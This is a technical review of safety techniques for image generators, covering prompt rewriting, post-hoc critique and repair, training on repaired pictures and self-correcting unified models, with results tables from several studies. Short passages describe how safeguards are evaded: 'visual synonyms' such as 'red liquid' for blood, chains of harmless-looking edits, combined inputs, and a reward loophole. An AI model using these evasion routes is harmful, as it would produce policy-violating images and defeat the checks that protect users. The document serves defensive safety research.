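where both scores run from 0 to 1. A very helpful but clearly unsafe answer might earn 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a safe alternative that is only moderately helpful earns 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Multiplying the scores works like a strict veto, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero.

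For images, OpenAI says it trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to transform harmful requests in this way. This restores the learning step of critique-and-revise, since the model that handles requests gets better at finding safe versions of them.

### The Images 2.0 test

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that violate its policy. It generated images even from prompts that its filters would normally block, so it could check afterwards which filters would have caught each violation. An automated grader judged each image ten times. OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the image broke the policy, but doesn't say how many of the ten judgments had to agree.

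Repeated votes remove most random mistakes. If each vote were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, six or more out of ten would be wrong for only about one picture in 6,800. But ten votes don't help if the grader misreads a picture the same way every time.

| Measure | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images, by grader consensus | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
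| Violations caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt check alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Violations caught by either check (combined recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outcomes: harmless or caught | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

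The percentages for caught and missed violations are shares of the violating images, while those for violating images and safe outcomes are shares of all images. To find how many violations would have reached the user, one has to divide the misses by all the images:

instant mode: 27 / 3,112 = 0.87%

thinking mode: 58 / 6,944 = 0.84%

The difference is far too small to matter, given that it is based on 27 and 58 pictures. But the system avoided harm differently in the two modes. In instant mode, 78.0% of the pictures were harmless before filtering and the filters caught another 21.1%. In thinking mode, 93.3% were harmless before filtering and the filters caught 5.8%. Users in thinking mode should therefore get a picture instead of a refusal more often, although the test didn't measure whether the pictures were useful to them. Thinking mode also relies less on the filters, which matters if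 someone bypasses them.

The two columns aren't perfectly comparable. Thinking mode produced so few violating images in its first run that OpenAI ran the prompts again to measure recall more accurately. Since 6,944 isn't a multiple of 3,112, some prompts must have contributed more images than others. Thinking mode also adds reasoning and web search, so rewriting may not explain the whole difference. These figures describe the product as of April 2026, and OpenAI released version 2.6 in November.

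### Why the filters miss more after rewriting

If the filters had caught the same share of violations in both modes, they would have missed about 18 in thinking mode instead of 58. They probably caught a smaller share in thinking mode because rewriting removes the obvious violations, which are the easiest to catch, and leaves the subtle ones. This is an inference from the table, not something OpenAI reports.

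The prompt check's recall fell much further than the image check's, which suggests that more of the remaining violations came from requests that looked harmless. The share of violations that only the image check caught also rose, from 19% to 40%.

Some of the misses may also be mistakes by the grader. If it wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless pictures as violating, and the filters correctly let them through, those pictures would make up about 12 of the 27 misses in instant mode and 32 of the 58 in thinking mode. But such mistakes would lower the recall of both checks in the same proportion, so they can't explain why the prompt check did so much worse.

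### Harm that the words don't reveal

Revising a request can't prevent a problem that the request gives no sign of. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew suggestive pictures for prompts as innocent as "An individual enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park". It also occasionally drew public figures when the prompt hadn't named any. Users can exploit this limitation with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood.

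Uploaded photographs are another problem for a rewriter that reads only text, because it can't tell whose picture the user wants to change. OpenAI's monitor for Images 2.5 avoids this by examining the photograph and the prompt together.

*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first problem by showing the rewriter what the generator drew. A small vision-language model receives the original prompt and the latest picture, then either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt for another attempt. Training rewards the model for pictures that are safer and closer to the request, with a small bonus for keeping a picture.

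The test used 300 of the I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the rate of unsafe outputs for each method, including POSI, an earlier rewriter that reads only the prompt.

| Generator | No rewriting | POSI | One round with the picture | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 49% | 24% | 18% | 13% |
| With Erased Stable Diffusion | 24% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| With Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 21% | 11% | 9% | 9% |

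Rewriting clearly works better when the rewriter can see the picture, and it can add to the protection from safety guidance or concept erasure. The absolute unsafe-output rates may be too low, because the Q16 classifier supplied part of the training reward and helped judge the results. Extra rounds of rewriting moved the pictures further from the original request. A larger rewriter kept them closer, but its unsafe-output rate after three rounds was 16%.

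Drawing a picture for every possible rewrite is slow. In Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, a language model first ranks the candidates by

score = distance from the original prompt + α × max(0, estimated risk − τ)

where τ is the highest acceptable risk and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. The lowest score wins. With τ = 0.05 and α = 10, for example, a rewrite at a distance of 0.3 with a risk of 0.04 scores 0.3. One at a distance of only 0.1 with a risk of 0.25 scores 2.1. The generator draws the winner, and a vision-language model checks the picture.

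The ranking shows that much about the picture can be predicted from text alone. At τ = 0.05, only 4.4% of pictures passed the check when SPOT didn't rank the prompts, compared with 90% for the 1% of candidates that the language model rated safest. SPOT found an acceptable picture for 96.4% of prompts. For the rest, it returns the last attempt even though that picture failed the check, which a real product should block.

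### A constitution learned from experiments

A good rewriter has to predict how changing a few words will change the picture. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) learn to predict this by experiment and call the resulting list of strategies a constitution. Unlike Anthropic's constitution, which describes how a model ought to behave, theirs describes how a model responds to changes in a prompt.

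Their method works as follows:

1. A language model makes small edits to a prompt, each of which adds, removes or replaces one concept, such as swapping a sheep for a goat.
2. The generator draws three pictures from the edited prompt, and an automatic judge scores how well they match it.
3. A language model summarises which kinds of edit worked and which didn't.
4. The system tests how well this summary predicts the judge's verdicts, then revises it using the mistakes.

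For image generators, the goal was to find edits that make pictures match their prompts less well. GPT-Image did poorly when an edit removed a word relating one object to another, while Google's Imagen 4 did poorly with details that conflicted with the setting. Using the constitution raised the share of prompts for which up to four edits achieved this goal: from 84% to 97% for Imagen 4, from 71% to 87% for DALL·E 3, and from 91% to 99% for GPT-Image.

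Given the finished constitution, a language model correctly predicted the judge's verdict 91–92% of the time without seeing the pictures. Kalibhat and colleagues didn't test safety, but the same approach with a safety critic as the judge could show which small edits reliably make a picture safe. It could equally help attackers find edits that make a picture unsafe. The results also depend on the judge being right, which Kalibhat and colleagues assume.

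### Changes nobody asked for

Rewriting can spoil requests that were already fine. In DALL·E 3, it sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an open image system whose rewriter also cleans up unsafe requests, and sets the standard that rewriting should never give a worse result than the original prompt.

Many rewriters fall well short of this. Lee and colleagues ran four of them on 3,000 harmless captions and measured their unsafe-output rates on I2P, using Stable Diffusion 1.5.

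| Method | Unsafe-output rate | Harmless prompts left unchanged | CLIPScore on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | – | 33.4 |
| POSI | 15% | 25.9% | 28.5 |
| Jeon and colleagues' method | 8% | 54.9% | 30.1 |
| VALOR | 18% | 92.4% | 33.3 |
| SPOT | 6% | 97.7% | 33.4 |

SPOT's results suggest that a rewriter can be both safer and more selective. Choosing which prompts to rewrite matters a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues made VALOR rewrite every prompt in one test, it missed no harmful prompts but changed every harmless one. With selection, it missed 11.2% of the harmful prompts and flagged 6.5% of the harmless ones.

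For risky prompts, some change is unavoidable. Lee and colleagues prove that

change in the distribution of pictures ≥ original risk − new risk

where the change is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of possible pictures. If a prompt gives a violating image 40% of the time, lowering this to 5% means changing the distribution by at least 0.35. A prompt that already meets the target needs no change. And when the harmful part is the whole point of the request, no rewrite can keep the meaning, so the system might as well refuse.

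Users may also not know that their request has been changed. The Decoder's *Nach diesen Regeln generiert OpenAIs DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT eure KI-Bilder* reproduces instructions telling ChatGPT to replace named people with generic descriptions, even when the user had asked for no changes. ChatGPT had to change "President" to "politician", because the job title could reveal who the person was. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* calls this rewriting "a stealth moderation system".

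A system can easily show the rewritten prompt. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* explains that its version of DALL·E 3 returns the new text to developers in a "revised_prompt" field. Showing the rewrite could help someone get around the rules, but it also lets everyone else see why their picture looks wrong and correct a bad rewrite. OpenAI doesn't say whether the thinking mode of Images 2.0 notifies users when it changes a request for safety reasons.

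## Can an unsafe picture be repaired after it is drawn?

A critic and an image editor can often repair an unsafe picture. In a test from *ReVision* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), people recognised prohibited content in about 96% of their judgements of the original pictures and 15% of their judgements of the edited ones. But image editors often fail even with correct instructions, and repeated editing can damage the rest of the picture. Researchers have also trained generators on repaired pictures, much as Constitutional AI trains a chatbot on rewritten answers, but they have mostly done so to remove single concepts such as nudity or to improve quality.

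### Looking before correcting

In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that people judge a picture's safety only after seeing it, so correction should also come after the picture is drawn. A prompt that looks dangerous may give a harmless picture, and changing the prompt in advance can needlessly spoil the request. A filter on finished pictures avoids this problem, but the user gets nothing when it blocks one. SafeEditor instead edits the unsafe picture into a safe one that stays close to the request.

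To train it, the researchers collected 21,753 unsafe prompts and 5,500 safe ones, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a picture for each. They processed the unsafe prompts as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives the prompt, the picture and the written rules for one category of harm, such as violence or hate.
2. It describes the picture, compares it with the rules, and chooses "accept" or "refine".
3. If it chooses "refine", it describes the smallest change that would fix the picture and writes a new prompt.
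4. Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws a picture from the new prompt, and the process repeats, for up to four rounds in all.

In one case, the first picture showed a person holding an insulting sign, so GPT-4o wrote a new prompt for a sign with a positive message. The second picture broke no rule but didn't match the new prompt. GPT-4o accepted the third.

Of the unsafe prompts, 12,595 took one round, 6,617 took two and 2,541 took three or four. If these counts include the round in which GPT-4o accepts the picture, as the examples suggest, 58% of the prompts produced an acceptable picture at the first attempt, which would support checking a picture before correcting it.

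The "edits" in this dataset are new pictures generated from changed prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because unsafe elements can be implicit, while editing models need concrete instructions. However, the method doesn't guarantee that the face or background will be the same in both pictures.

SafeEditor is Nexus-Gen, a unified multimodal model, fine-tuned on this data to correct other generators' pictures. In each round it writes a judgement and a suggested change, then produces an edited picture. When it accepts the picture, it writes only text and stops. For a prompt that asked for a real image of a mouth full of bacteria, it replaced the realistic picture with abstract textures and colours. The edited picture is less disgusting, but a dentist who needed an illustration could not use it.

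### Is it better than changing the prompt?

The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. PromptGuard and SAFREE are competing methods that change the prompt or its encoding. GPT-4o judged whether each picture was safe. It also rated, from 1 to 3, how well the picture expressed the intent behind an unsafe request in a harmless way.

| Method | Pictures judged safe | Harmless expression of intent | CLIPScore |
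|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 1.79 | 33.6 |
| PromptGuard | 96.9% | 1.69 | 25.1 |
| SAFREE | 93.8% | 1.86 | 32.3 |
| SafeEditor | 94.4% | 1.88 | 32.6 |

SafeEditor is clearly more faithful to requests than PromptGuard, but PromptGuard is safer. SafeEditor's lead over SAFREE is very small, and GPT-4o's ratings may be biased towards SafeEditor because GPT-4o also wrote the verdicts in SafeEditor's training data. SafeEditor lowered the unsafe-output rate of Stable Diffusion 3.5, Janus-Pro and Show-o with little change in CLIPScore. The researchers didn't compare SafeEditor with safety guidance.

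The evidence on over-refusal is weaker. On the I2P prompts, SafeEditor had a false-alarm rate of 0.35%, compared with 0.78% to 38% for four filters. But a filter's false alarm is any harmless picture it flags, while SafeEditor's is a harmless picture it still hasn't accepted after three rounds. SafeEditor's rate therefore leaves out harmless pictures that it needlessly changes and then accepts.

Zhang and colleagues also cite LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, as evidence that the edits are small. The score is 0.507 both with and without SafeEditor. An unedited picture compared with itself would score 0, so the pictures must have been compared with something else, and the scores don't measure how much SafeEditor changed them.

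Training without the written reasoning made pictures safer but less faithful to the prompt, so the criticism seems to help preserve what the user wanted. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, large models could skip the criticism with little loss. Extra rounds of editing improved safety, but by the third round the researchers saw some "over-caution" that lowered overall image quality.

### Changing only the unsafe part

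ReVision makes more local repairs. A vision-language model reads a written policy, finds each violation, draws a box around it and describes a safe replacement. An existing editor then works out which parts of the picture to change.

On its own, the editor often changed too much. When it dressed a nude woman, it also altered the clothed man beside her, and when it replaced Brad Pitt, it changed his neighbour too. Singh and colleagues fixed this by allowing changes only where the editor's mask and the critic's box overlap:

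final mask = editor's mask AND critic's box

In pictures with several subjects, restricting edits to a box reduced the average change outside it, measured by LPIPS, from 0.166 to 0.058. The box blocks edits there by design, so the reduction mostly confirms that the method works as intended. The box can't protect harmless objects inside it.

In the human test, 35 students looked at 18 original and 18 edited pictures. Some of the 15% who still reported prohibited content gave only a general description, such as "superhero", and excluding those answers lowers the figure to 10%. However, a picture can be repaired only if the critic finds the problem, which it did for 88% of the full set of 800 pictures. Some of the misses may be pictures in which the generator never drew the prohibited content. When GPT-4o served as the critic, it declined to answer for 41 pictures, 40 of which contained public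 figures. A product would need to block such pictures by default.

### Why pixels are harder to revise than words

A language model can rewrite one sentence and copy the rest exactly. Many image editors instead encode the whole picture and draw it again, which slightly changes even the parts that should stay the same. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes how the damage accumulates when each edit starts from the imperfect copy left by the previous one.

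*MTEdit* (2026) measured image quality over eight successive edits to 5,000 pictures. All systems scored similarly after the first edit. By the eighth, scores had fallen to 3.51 for Seedream 5.0 Lite, 3.70 for Nano Banana 2 and 3.83 for GPT Image 2, while scores for the paper's own method for constructing edit sequences stayed between 4.27 and 4.30. Each sequence contained different edits rather than repeated attempts at one repair, but a safety system that kept editing its latest picture could lose quality in the same way.

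The damage can be hard to notice. *Agent Banana* (2026) reports that each edit can look realistic while untouched areas gradually take on textures the editor tends to produce. A person's identity can also drift. In an example from *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026), where training included no specific protection for identity, a chef began to look different after the first edit and had changed substantially by the tenth. *ACEdit* (2026) notes that existing models can maintain quality over repeated edits that keep replacing both the subject and the background, but this is little help for repair, which should keep most of the picture.

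One solution is to start every edit from the original picture. In *EditThinker* (2025), a separate critic examines the latest result and rewrites the instruction, and the editor applies the new instruction to the original. The loop stops when the critic's score reaches 8 or after five rounds. Another solution is to copy the areas that should not change back from the original after each edit.

Neither solution helps if the repaired picture still implies what the editor removed. Suppose a picture shows a man pointing a gun at someone who is kneeling with raised hands. If the editor removes the gun, the picture still shows a threat. The critic therefore has to judge the whole edited picture again, not just check that the gun is gone.

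### How often does a correct instruction work?

A repair can fail because of either the critic or the editor. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes using the GenEval test. GenEval records exactly what is wrong with each picture, such as a missing object or a wrong colour, so a program could write the correct editing instruction. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the same editor throughout.

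| Source of the instruction | Faulty pictures repaired, of 1,324 | Correct pictures broken, of 888 |
|---|---|---|
| One general instruction for all pictures | 246 (19%) | 63 (7.1%) |
| Untrained critic | 226 (17%) | 23 (2.6%) |
| Critic trained on correct instructions | 420 (32%) | 18 (2.0%) |
| Correct instructions | 512 (39%) | 0 |

The untrained critic identified the right error and object in only 39% of faulty pictures. When a picture had too few objects, its instructions to the editor were more often to remove objects than to add them. Training fixed much of this, but even with correct instructions, 61% of faulty pictures stayed faulty, as did 68% of those from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The real success rate is probably lower, since a person who checked 100 apparent repairs to Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures confirmed only 72.

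Safety repairs may be easier, because the most common failure was that an object the repair should have added never appeared, while many safety repairs remove or replace something. But damaging harmless pictures matters more for safety. If violations are as rare as in the earlier filter example (1 in 10,000), a system that damages 2% of harmless pictures will damage about 200 of them for every violating picture it receives.

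### Repair, refuse or redraw?

Refusing to show a picture takes the least compute and reliably stops any picture that the critic has correctly flagged. But when the critic wrongly flags a harmless picture, the user gets no picture at all. With repair, the user still gets one, but may not notice that the system has altered it.

Repair takes a few extra seconds. In ReVision, the critic took 7.2 seconds per picture with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.6 seconds with a smaller model on a local computer. Editing added one or two seconds for each problem. A product that already checks every finished picture would need extra time only to edit the pictures it flags.

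Redrawing from a revised prompt avoids the damage that editing can cause, but it may lose a composition the user liked. Redrawing makes sense when the unsafe content is the main subject, while editing suits a small problem such as a hate symbol on a wall in a street scene. In a sample of Agarwal and colleagues' pictures, trying once more with the same prompt fixed 16% of the faulty ones, while editing with correct instructions fixed 37%. The two were about equal for counting errors.

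### Pictures that should be discarded

SafeEditor's rules ban intimate images made without consent and all sexual content involving anyone under 18. But its training data only includes choices to accept or refine a picture, so the system would try to repair such a picture instead of discarding it.

Repairing a sexual picture of a real person by adding clothes is a mistake, because the person never agreed to the scene and the edit may leave the same pose, setting and sexual suggestion. Someone could also use the repaired picture as a convincing starting point and undo the edit with another tool. If the system quietly returns an acceptable picture, the user can keep trying, whereas a refusal can trigger a review of the account and, where a child is involved, a report to the authorities.

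### Training the generator on repaired pictures

Several teams have used repaired pictures to train generators. An early example, *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024), explains why it helps to pair each unsafe picture with a repaired one. If training only pushes a model away from a picture of a nude woman in a forest, the model may also get worse at drawing women and forests. A matching picture of the woman clothed shows the model what to keep.

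To make the second picture, the researchers partly cover the first with noise, then remove the noise while steering away from "naked" and towards "dressed". They found that changing words in the prompt and drawing again often altered unrelated details. Training on the pairs with direct preference optimisation blocked nearly 90% of attempts to recover nudity under each attack they tested. Violence was harder, and they had to split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror.

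Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, have an editing model make the safe version, and discard pairs whose structure differs too much. They then adapt the target from Erased Stable Diffusion:

target = safe prediction − η × (unsafe prediction − safe prediction)

The safe prediction, which uses the repaired picture and its caption, replaces the prediction made without a prompt. The model therefore learns both to avoid the unsafe concept and to draw a particular safe alternative. VisualErase, described earlier, also trains on repaired pictures, and Xiang and colleagues needed only 109 pairs for nudity.

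Redrawn pictures can also work if researchers select them carefully. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) drew several candidates from minimally changed prompts, then used automatic checks and human reviewers to choose the best matches. An add-on module trained on the chosen pictures cut Stable Diffusion 1.4's unsafe-output rate on I2P from 27% to 7%.

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the full critique-and-revise loop, though its method was built to improve quality. One vision-language model criticises a picture, another turns the criticism into editing instructions, and an editor carries them out. A reward model then scores both versions, and the generator trains on the pair. Only about 60% of edits scored higher than the original. For the rest, the method treats the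 original as the preferred picture, whereas the supervised stage of Constitutional AI always trains on the rewrite.

Whether criticism helped depended on which model wrote it. GPT-4o wrote better editing instructions with no criticism than with its own, and it wrote the best ones with criticism from LLaVA-Critic, a model trained to evaluate pictures.

No published work appears to have used a broad written constitution to criticise and repair unsafe pictures and then trained the generator on the repairs, but two projects do part of this. *SafetyPairs* (2025) starts from a written policy, generates an editing instruction for each unsafe picture, and rejects edits that change too much, such as one that needlessly altered a flag. SafeEditor's dataset contains written rules, criticisms and corrected pictures, but it is used to train an editor rather than the generator. Training a generator on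 repaired pictures would have to leave out some of the worst harms, because each repair requires an unsafe original, and nobody should create child sexual abuse material for this purpose.

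## Can a model that both sees and draws criticise its own pictures?

A model that both sees and draws can find and repair faults in its own pictures, but it needs special training to do this reliably. In a September 2026 experiment, a model with such training repaired 65% of its pictures that didn't match their prompts, while a version trained only to imitate good repairs fixed 21%. The experiment tested objects, colours and positions, not safety rules. Other researchers tested the safety of models that both see and draw, and found that most of the models drew harmful pictures more readily than they wrote harmful text.

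### What a diffusion model can report

Even an ordinary diffusion model can reveal something about a finished picture, although it can't put it into words. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turn Stable Diffusion into a classifier without any further training:

1. A program adds random noise to the picture.
2. The model predicts that noise several times, each time with a different caption as the prompt.
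3. The program measures how far each prediction is from the noise it added.
4. After many repeats with different noise, the caption with the lowest average error wins.

This works because a caption that fits the picture should help the model work out what is picture and what is noise. The errors also give a probability for each caption:

P(caption i) = exp(−error_i) / Σ exp(−error_j)

Suppose the average error, summed over the whole grid, is 812 with the caption "a sleeping man" and 815 with "a dead man". The first caption then gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. The errors vary much more between samples of noise than between captions, so the program has to use the same noise for every caption.

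The method is slow. Classifying one picture of a pet took 18 seconds on a single graphics card, and choosing among the ImageNet dataset's 1,000 categories took about 1,000 seconds. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) describes a similar method that gives some noise levels more weight than others.

*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis et al., 2025) tested whether diffusion models classify their own pictures better than other models' pictures. Three versions of Stable Diffusion drew pictures from GenEval prompts and then matched pictures to captions. Each version did well on its own pictures and much worse on the others'. On existing benchmarks, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored lower than the older versions (39% against 43%), although it is the better generator, and all three were weak at counting.

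A critic has to recognise failed pictures, but Jeong and colleagues mainly used pictures that three people had all approved as correct. The good results on a model's own pictures therefore have limited relevance to self-criticism. For prompts about position, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew only 6 correct pictures out of 400, so that part of the test left out almost all the failures a critic would need to catch.

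Safety researchers have used the same ability to adjust safety guidance while the model draws. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, 2024) estimate the probability p that the picture contains something unwanted and steer away from it more strongly as p rises. The strength of the guidance is proportional to p / (1 − p), which is 9 when p is 0.90 and 99 when p is 0.99, so a small error in a high estimate greatly changes the strength.

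Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, avoid this problem by comparing noise predictions directly:

presence = ‖prompt − unconditional‖² − ‖prompt − unwanted concept‖²

The result is positive when the prediction for the prompt is closer to the prediction for the unwanted concept than to the unconditional prediction. With the numbers from the earlier Safe Latent Diffusion example (0.10 unconditional, 0.30 for the prompt and 0.40 for the concept), presence is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Flipping the signs of all three predictions still gives 0.03, a case that Safe Latent Diffusion's threshold misses.

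The full method combines this measure with evidence from earlier steps. It corrects the picture only when the total passes a threshold, and the correction is proportional to the excess. Choi and colleagues report that this makes adversarial prompts less successful without an outside classifier. But the model measures only how strongly one named concept is present, which isn't enough for a critique.

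### Judging better than it draws

A unified multimodal model can explain what is wrong in words. It may even recognise a mistake that it can't avoid making, such as drawing four kites when asked for three. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this gap "conduction aphasia", after a speech disorder in which people understand words but struggle to repeat them. Their method, UniCorn, uses the stronger ability to train the weaker one. A single model, BAGEL, plays three roles:

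1. As proposer, it writes 5,000 prompts in ten categories.
2. As solver, it draws eight pictures for each prompt.
3. As judge, it reasons through written criteria for the category and scores each picture from 0 to 10.

BAGEL then trains on the best pictures and on exercises built from the rest of the process. It learns to recover the prompt from a good picture, to predict the judge's verdict, and to turn a low-scoring picture and its criticism into a high-scoring picture for the same prompt. Training took about seven hours on eight graphics processors and used no human labels or outside model. BAGEL improved on three tests of image generation, none of which measures safety. Its scores rose by 4 points on GenEval, 5 on WISE, which tests prompts that require world knowledge, and 6.5 on OneIG.

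The "revised" picture in the last exercise is a separate drawing that happened to score higher than the first, so the exercise only resembles critique-and-revise. Because the two pictures may differ in every detail, the model doesn't learn to keep what was already right.

A bigger limitation is that BAGEL can't learn to correct a fault that it fails to detect when judging. Han and colleagues also introduce a test, UniCycle, that can hide such faults. The model draws a picture and answers questions about it, and an outside judge checks the answers against the original prompt. If the prompt asks for three kites, a model that draws four but counts three would still give the expected answer.

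### Learning to repair its own pictures

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, train BAGEL to find and fix faults in its own pictures. After drawing a picture, the model writes a short assessment of it. It then either stops or writes an editing instruction and carries it out. It can make up to three edits, and it sees the earlier pictures and comments each time.

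BAGEL starts its training by imitating 29,529 sequences in which GPT-5.5 criticised another generator's pictures and an editing model corrected them. It learned to follow the format 95% of the time, but its corrections often failed. When asked for a dog and a tie, for example, it went back and forth between them.

Imitation falls short because it rewards the model for sounding like the example, whether or not the next picture improves. BAGEL could make good repairs, though. At the start of the next stage, when it had learned almost only from imitation, a single attempt repaired a wrong picture 23% of the time, but at least one of 16 attempts succeeded for 78% of wrong pictures.

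That next stage is group-relative reinforcement learning. BAGEL makes 16 attempts per prompt, all starting from the same first picture. If each attempt began with its own picture, one might score well just because its first picture was already right, and training would reinforce whatever the model had written about it. With a shared first picture, the differences in score come from the corrections.

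A separate program based on object detectors scores every picture. A correct picture gets 1, and a wrong one gets less than 0.5 depending on how close it is. The reward for a whole attempt is

reward = final score + 0.3 × total improvement + 0.3 × (total improvement − largest single improvement) − 0.5 × total damage − 0.5 if the model stops at a wrong picture

An attempt that goes from 0.25 to 1 in one edit and stays there earns 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 1.225. The reward has a small loophole, because an attempt that repairs the picture, breaks it and repairs it again earns more, 1 + 0.45 + 0.225 − 0.375 = 1.30. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this, because it broke more pictures when the researchers removed the term that creates the loophole.

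The reward for each attempt updates both the writing and drawing parts of the model. The table shows scores on GenEval, including two comparisons in which BAGEL had no extra training.

| Version of BAGEL | First picture | After editing | Wrong pictures repaired | Right pictures broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, checks its own pictures | 71 | 77 | 27.6% | 3.6% |
| Untrained, GPT-5.5 as critic | 71 | 79 | 27.6% | – |
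| Imitation only | 70 | 72 | 20.6% | 6.5% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 73 | 84 | 64.9% | 8.8% |

Training by imitation did worse than telling the untrained model to check its work three times. With reinforcement learning, the first edit added 9 points and the next two brought the total gain to 11. The model also improved on tests it hadn't trained for. It scored 74 on WISE, compared with 55 for the untrained model and 63 after imitation.

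Much of the improvement came from better instructions. Fan and colleagues took 154 wrong pictures and changed only the instruction, keeping the drawing part of the model and the random noise the same. The fully trained model's instructions repaired 48% of the pictures, while the imitation-only model's repaired 21%. Program-written instructions that spelled out every requirement repaired only 28%. The critic therefore needs to learn what its editor can do, as well as how to describe the fault accurately. This may help explain why so many repairs failed in Agarwal and colleagues' test even when the instructions were correct.

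A simple classifier reading BAGEL's internal activations could tell right pictures from wrong ones about equally well at every stage of training. Training therefore seems to have taught the model to use information about mistakes that it already had.

The trained model never stopped early, so it made three edits even when its first picture was right. As a result, its accuracy on the easiest prompts, which ask for a single object, fell from 100% to 95%. Both results would be a problem for safety. If violations are rare, a system like this would mostly edit harmless pictures.

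The other problem is that reinforcement learning didn't directly train the model to draw a better first picture, and the first picture's score hardly changed. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the model learns to give the better answer straight away. BAGEL also can't run the whole loop on its own. A separate program feeds each picture back to it, so anyone running the model on their own computer could keep the first picture.

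Fan and colleagues didn't test safety. The same training could in principle use a safety score, but the detectors in this experiment check facts such as whether a picture contains three kites. A reward for "don't humiliate anyone" would depend on a much less reliable judge.

### Are unified models safer?

The ability to understand pictures hasn't made unified models safe generators. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 6,802 cases covering seven combinations of input and output. They built several versions of each case around the same harmful result. One version might ask for the picture in a single prompt, while another reaches it through a series of edits that each look harmless.

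The table shows unsafe-output rates for some of the models. The last column gives the rates for text answers to text questions, which the researchers based on a different set of harms.

| Model | Picture from a prompt | Editing a picture | Combining two pictures | Four turns | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% | 36.4% |
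| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% | 54.5% |
| Nexus-Gen | 42.6% | 40.2% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 43.1% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% | 44.3% |

Combining pictures was the riskiest task for GPT-5, but for Gemini 2.5 it was no riskier than an ordinary prompt. Gemini's riskiest task was a series of edits. Checking each input separately can miss the harm in both tasks, because it appears only when the inputs are combined.

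Nexus-Gen (the model behind SafeEditor) and OmniGen2 look safest on the complicated tasks, but possibly only because they couldn't follow the instructions. Both commercial models are from 2025, and newer versions may do better.

GPT-5 usually refused harmful text requests in its own words, but this behaviour didn't carry over to drawing. Whenever a picture request to GPT-5 or Gemini was refused, the surrounding system had blocked it, probably with a separate filter.

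Lee and colleagues also asked the models whether their own outputs were unsafe and compared their answers with those of outside judges. For most of the models, the answers matched about 60% of the time. This may be no better than chance, because the agreement rate, unlike Cohen's kappa, doesn't correct for chance. GPT-5 had the safest outputs but a low agreement rate, so the rate is a poor guide to how safe a model is.

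The outside judges aren't fully independent of the models they assessed, since two of the three were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano. However, their average ratings correlated closely with human ratings (0.96).

### Planning before drawing

A unified model can also use its understanding to write a plan for a picture before drawing it. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested this on prompts for sexual content. The table shows the rate of unsafe outputs without and with a plan, as judged by a vision-language model.

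| Prompts | Janus-Pro, no plan | With plan | BAGEL, no plan | With plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | 70.9% | 64.2% | 66.7% | 67.4% |
| Borderline | 94.1% | 81.4% | 93.3% | 88.1% |
| Explicit | 97.4% | 81.0% | 95.3% | 88.7% |

With planning, all three classifiers flagged fewer of Janus-Pro's pictures on all three sets of prompts. The share of BAGEL's pictures that were flagged fell in five of nine comparisons and rose in four, although Wang and Huang describe the reduction as consistent across models. For explicit prompts, the nudity detector NudeNet flagged 77.0% of BAGEL's pictures without a plan and 78.9% with one.

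The researchers read the plans and found that many described the scene in more neutral terms than the prompt did. Planning therefore works much like rewriting the request and has the same weakness. Wang and Huang also found that unsafe material from one ability, understanding or drawing, can lead the other to produce unsafe output.

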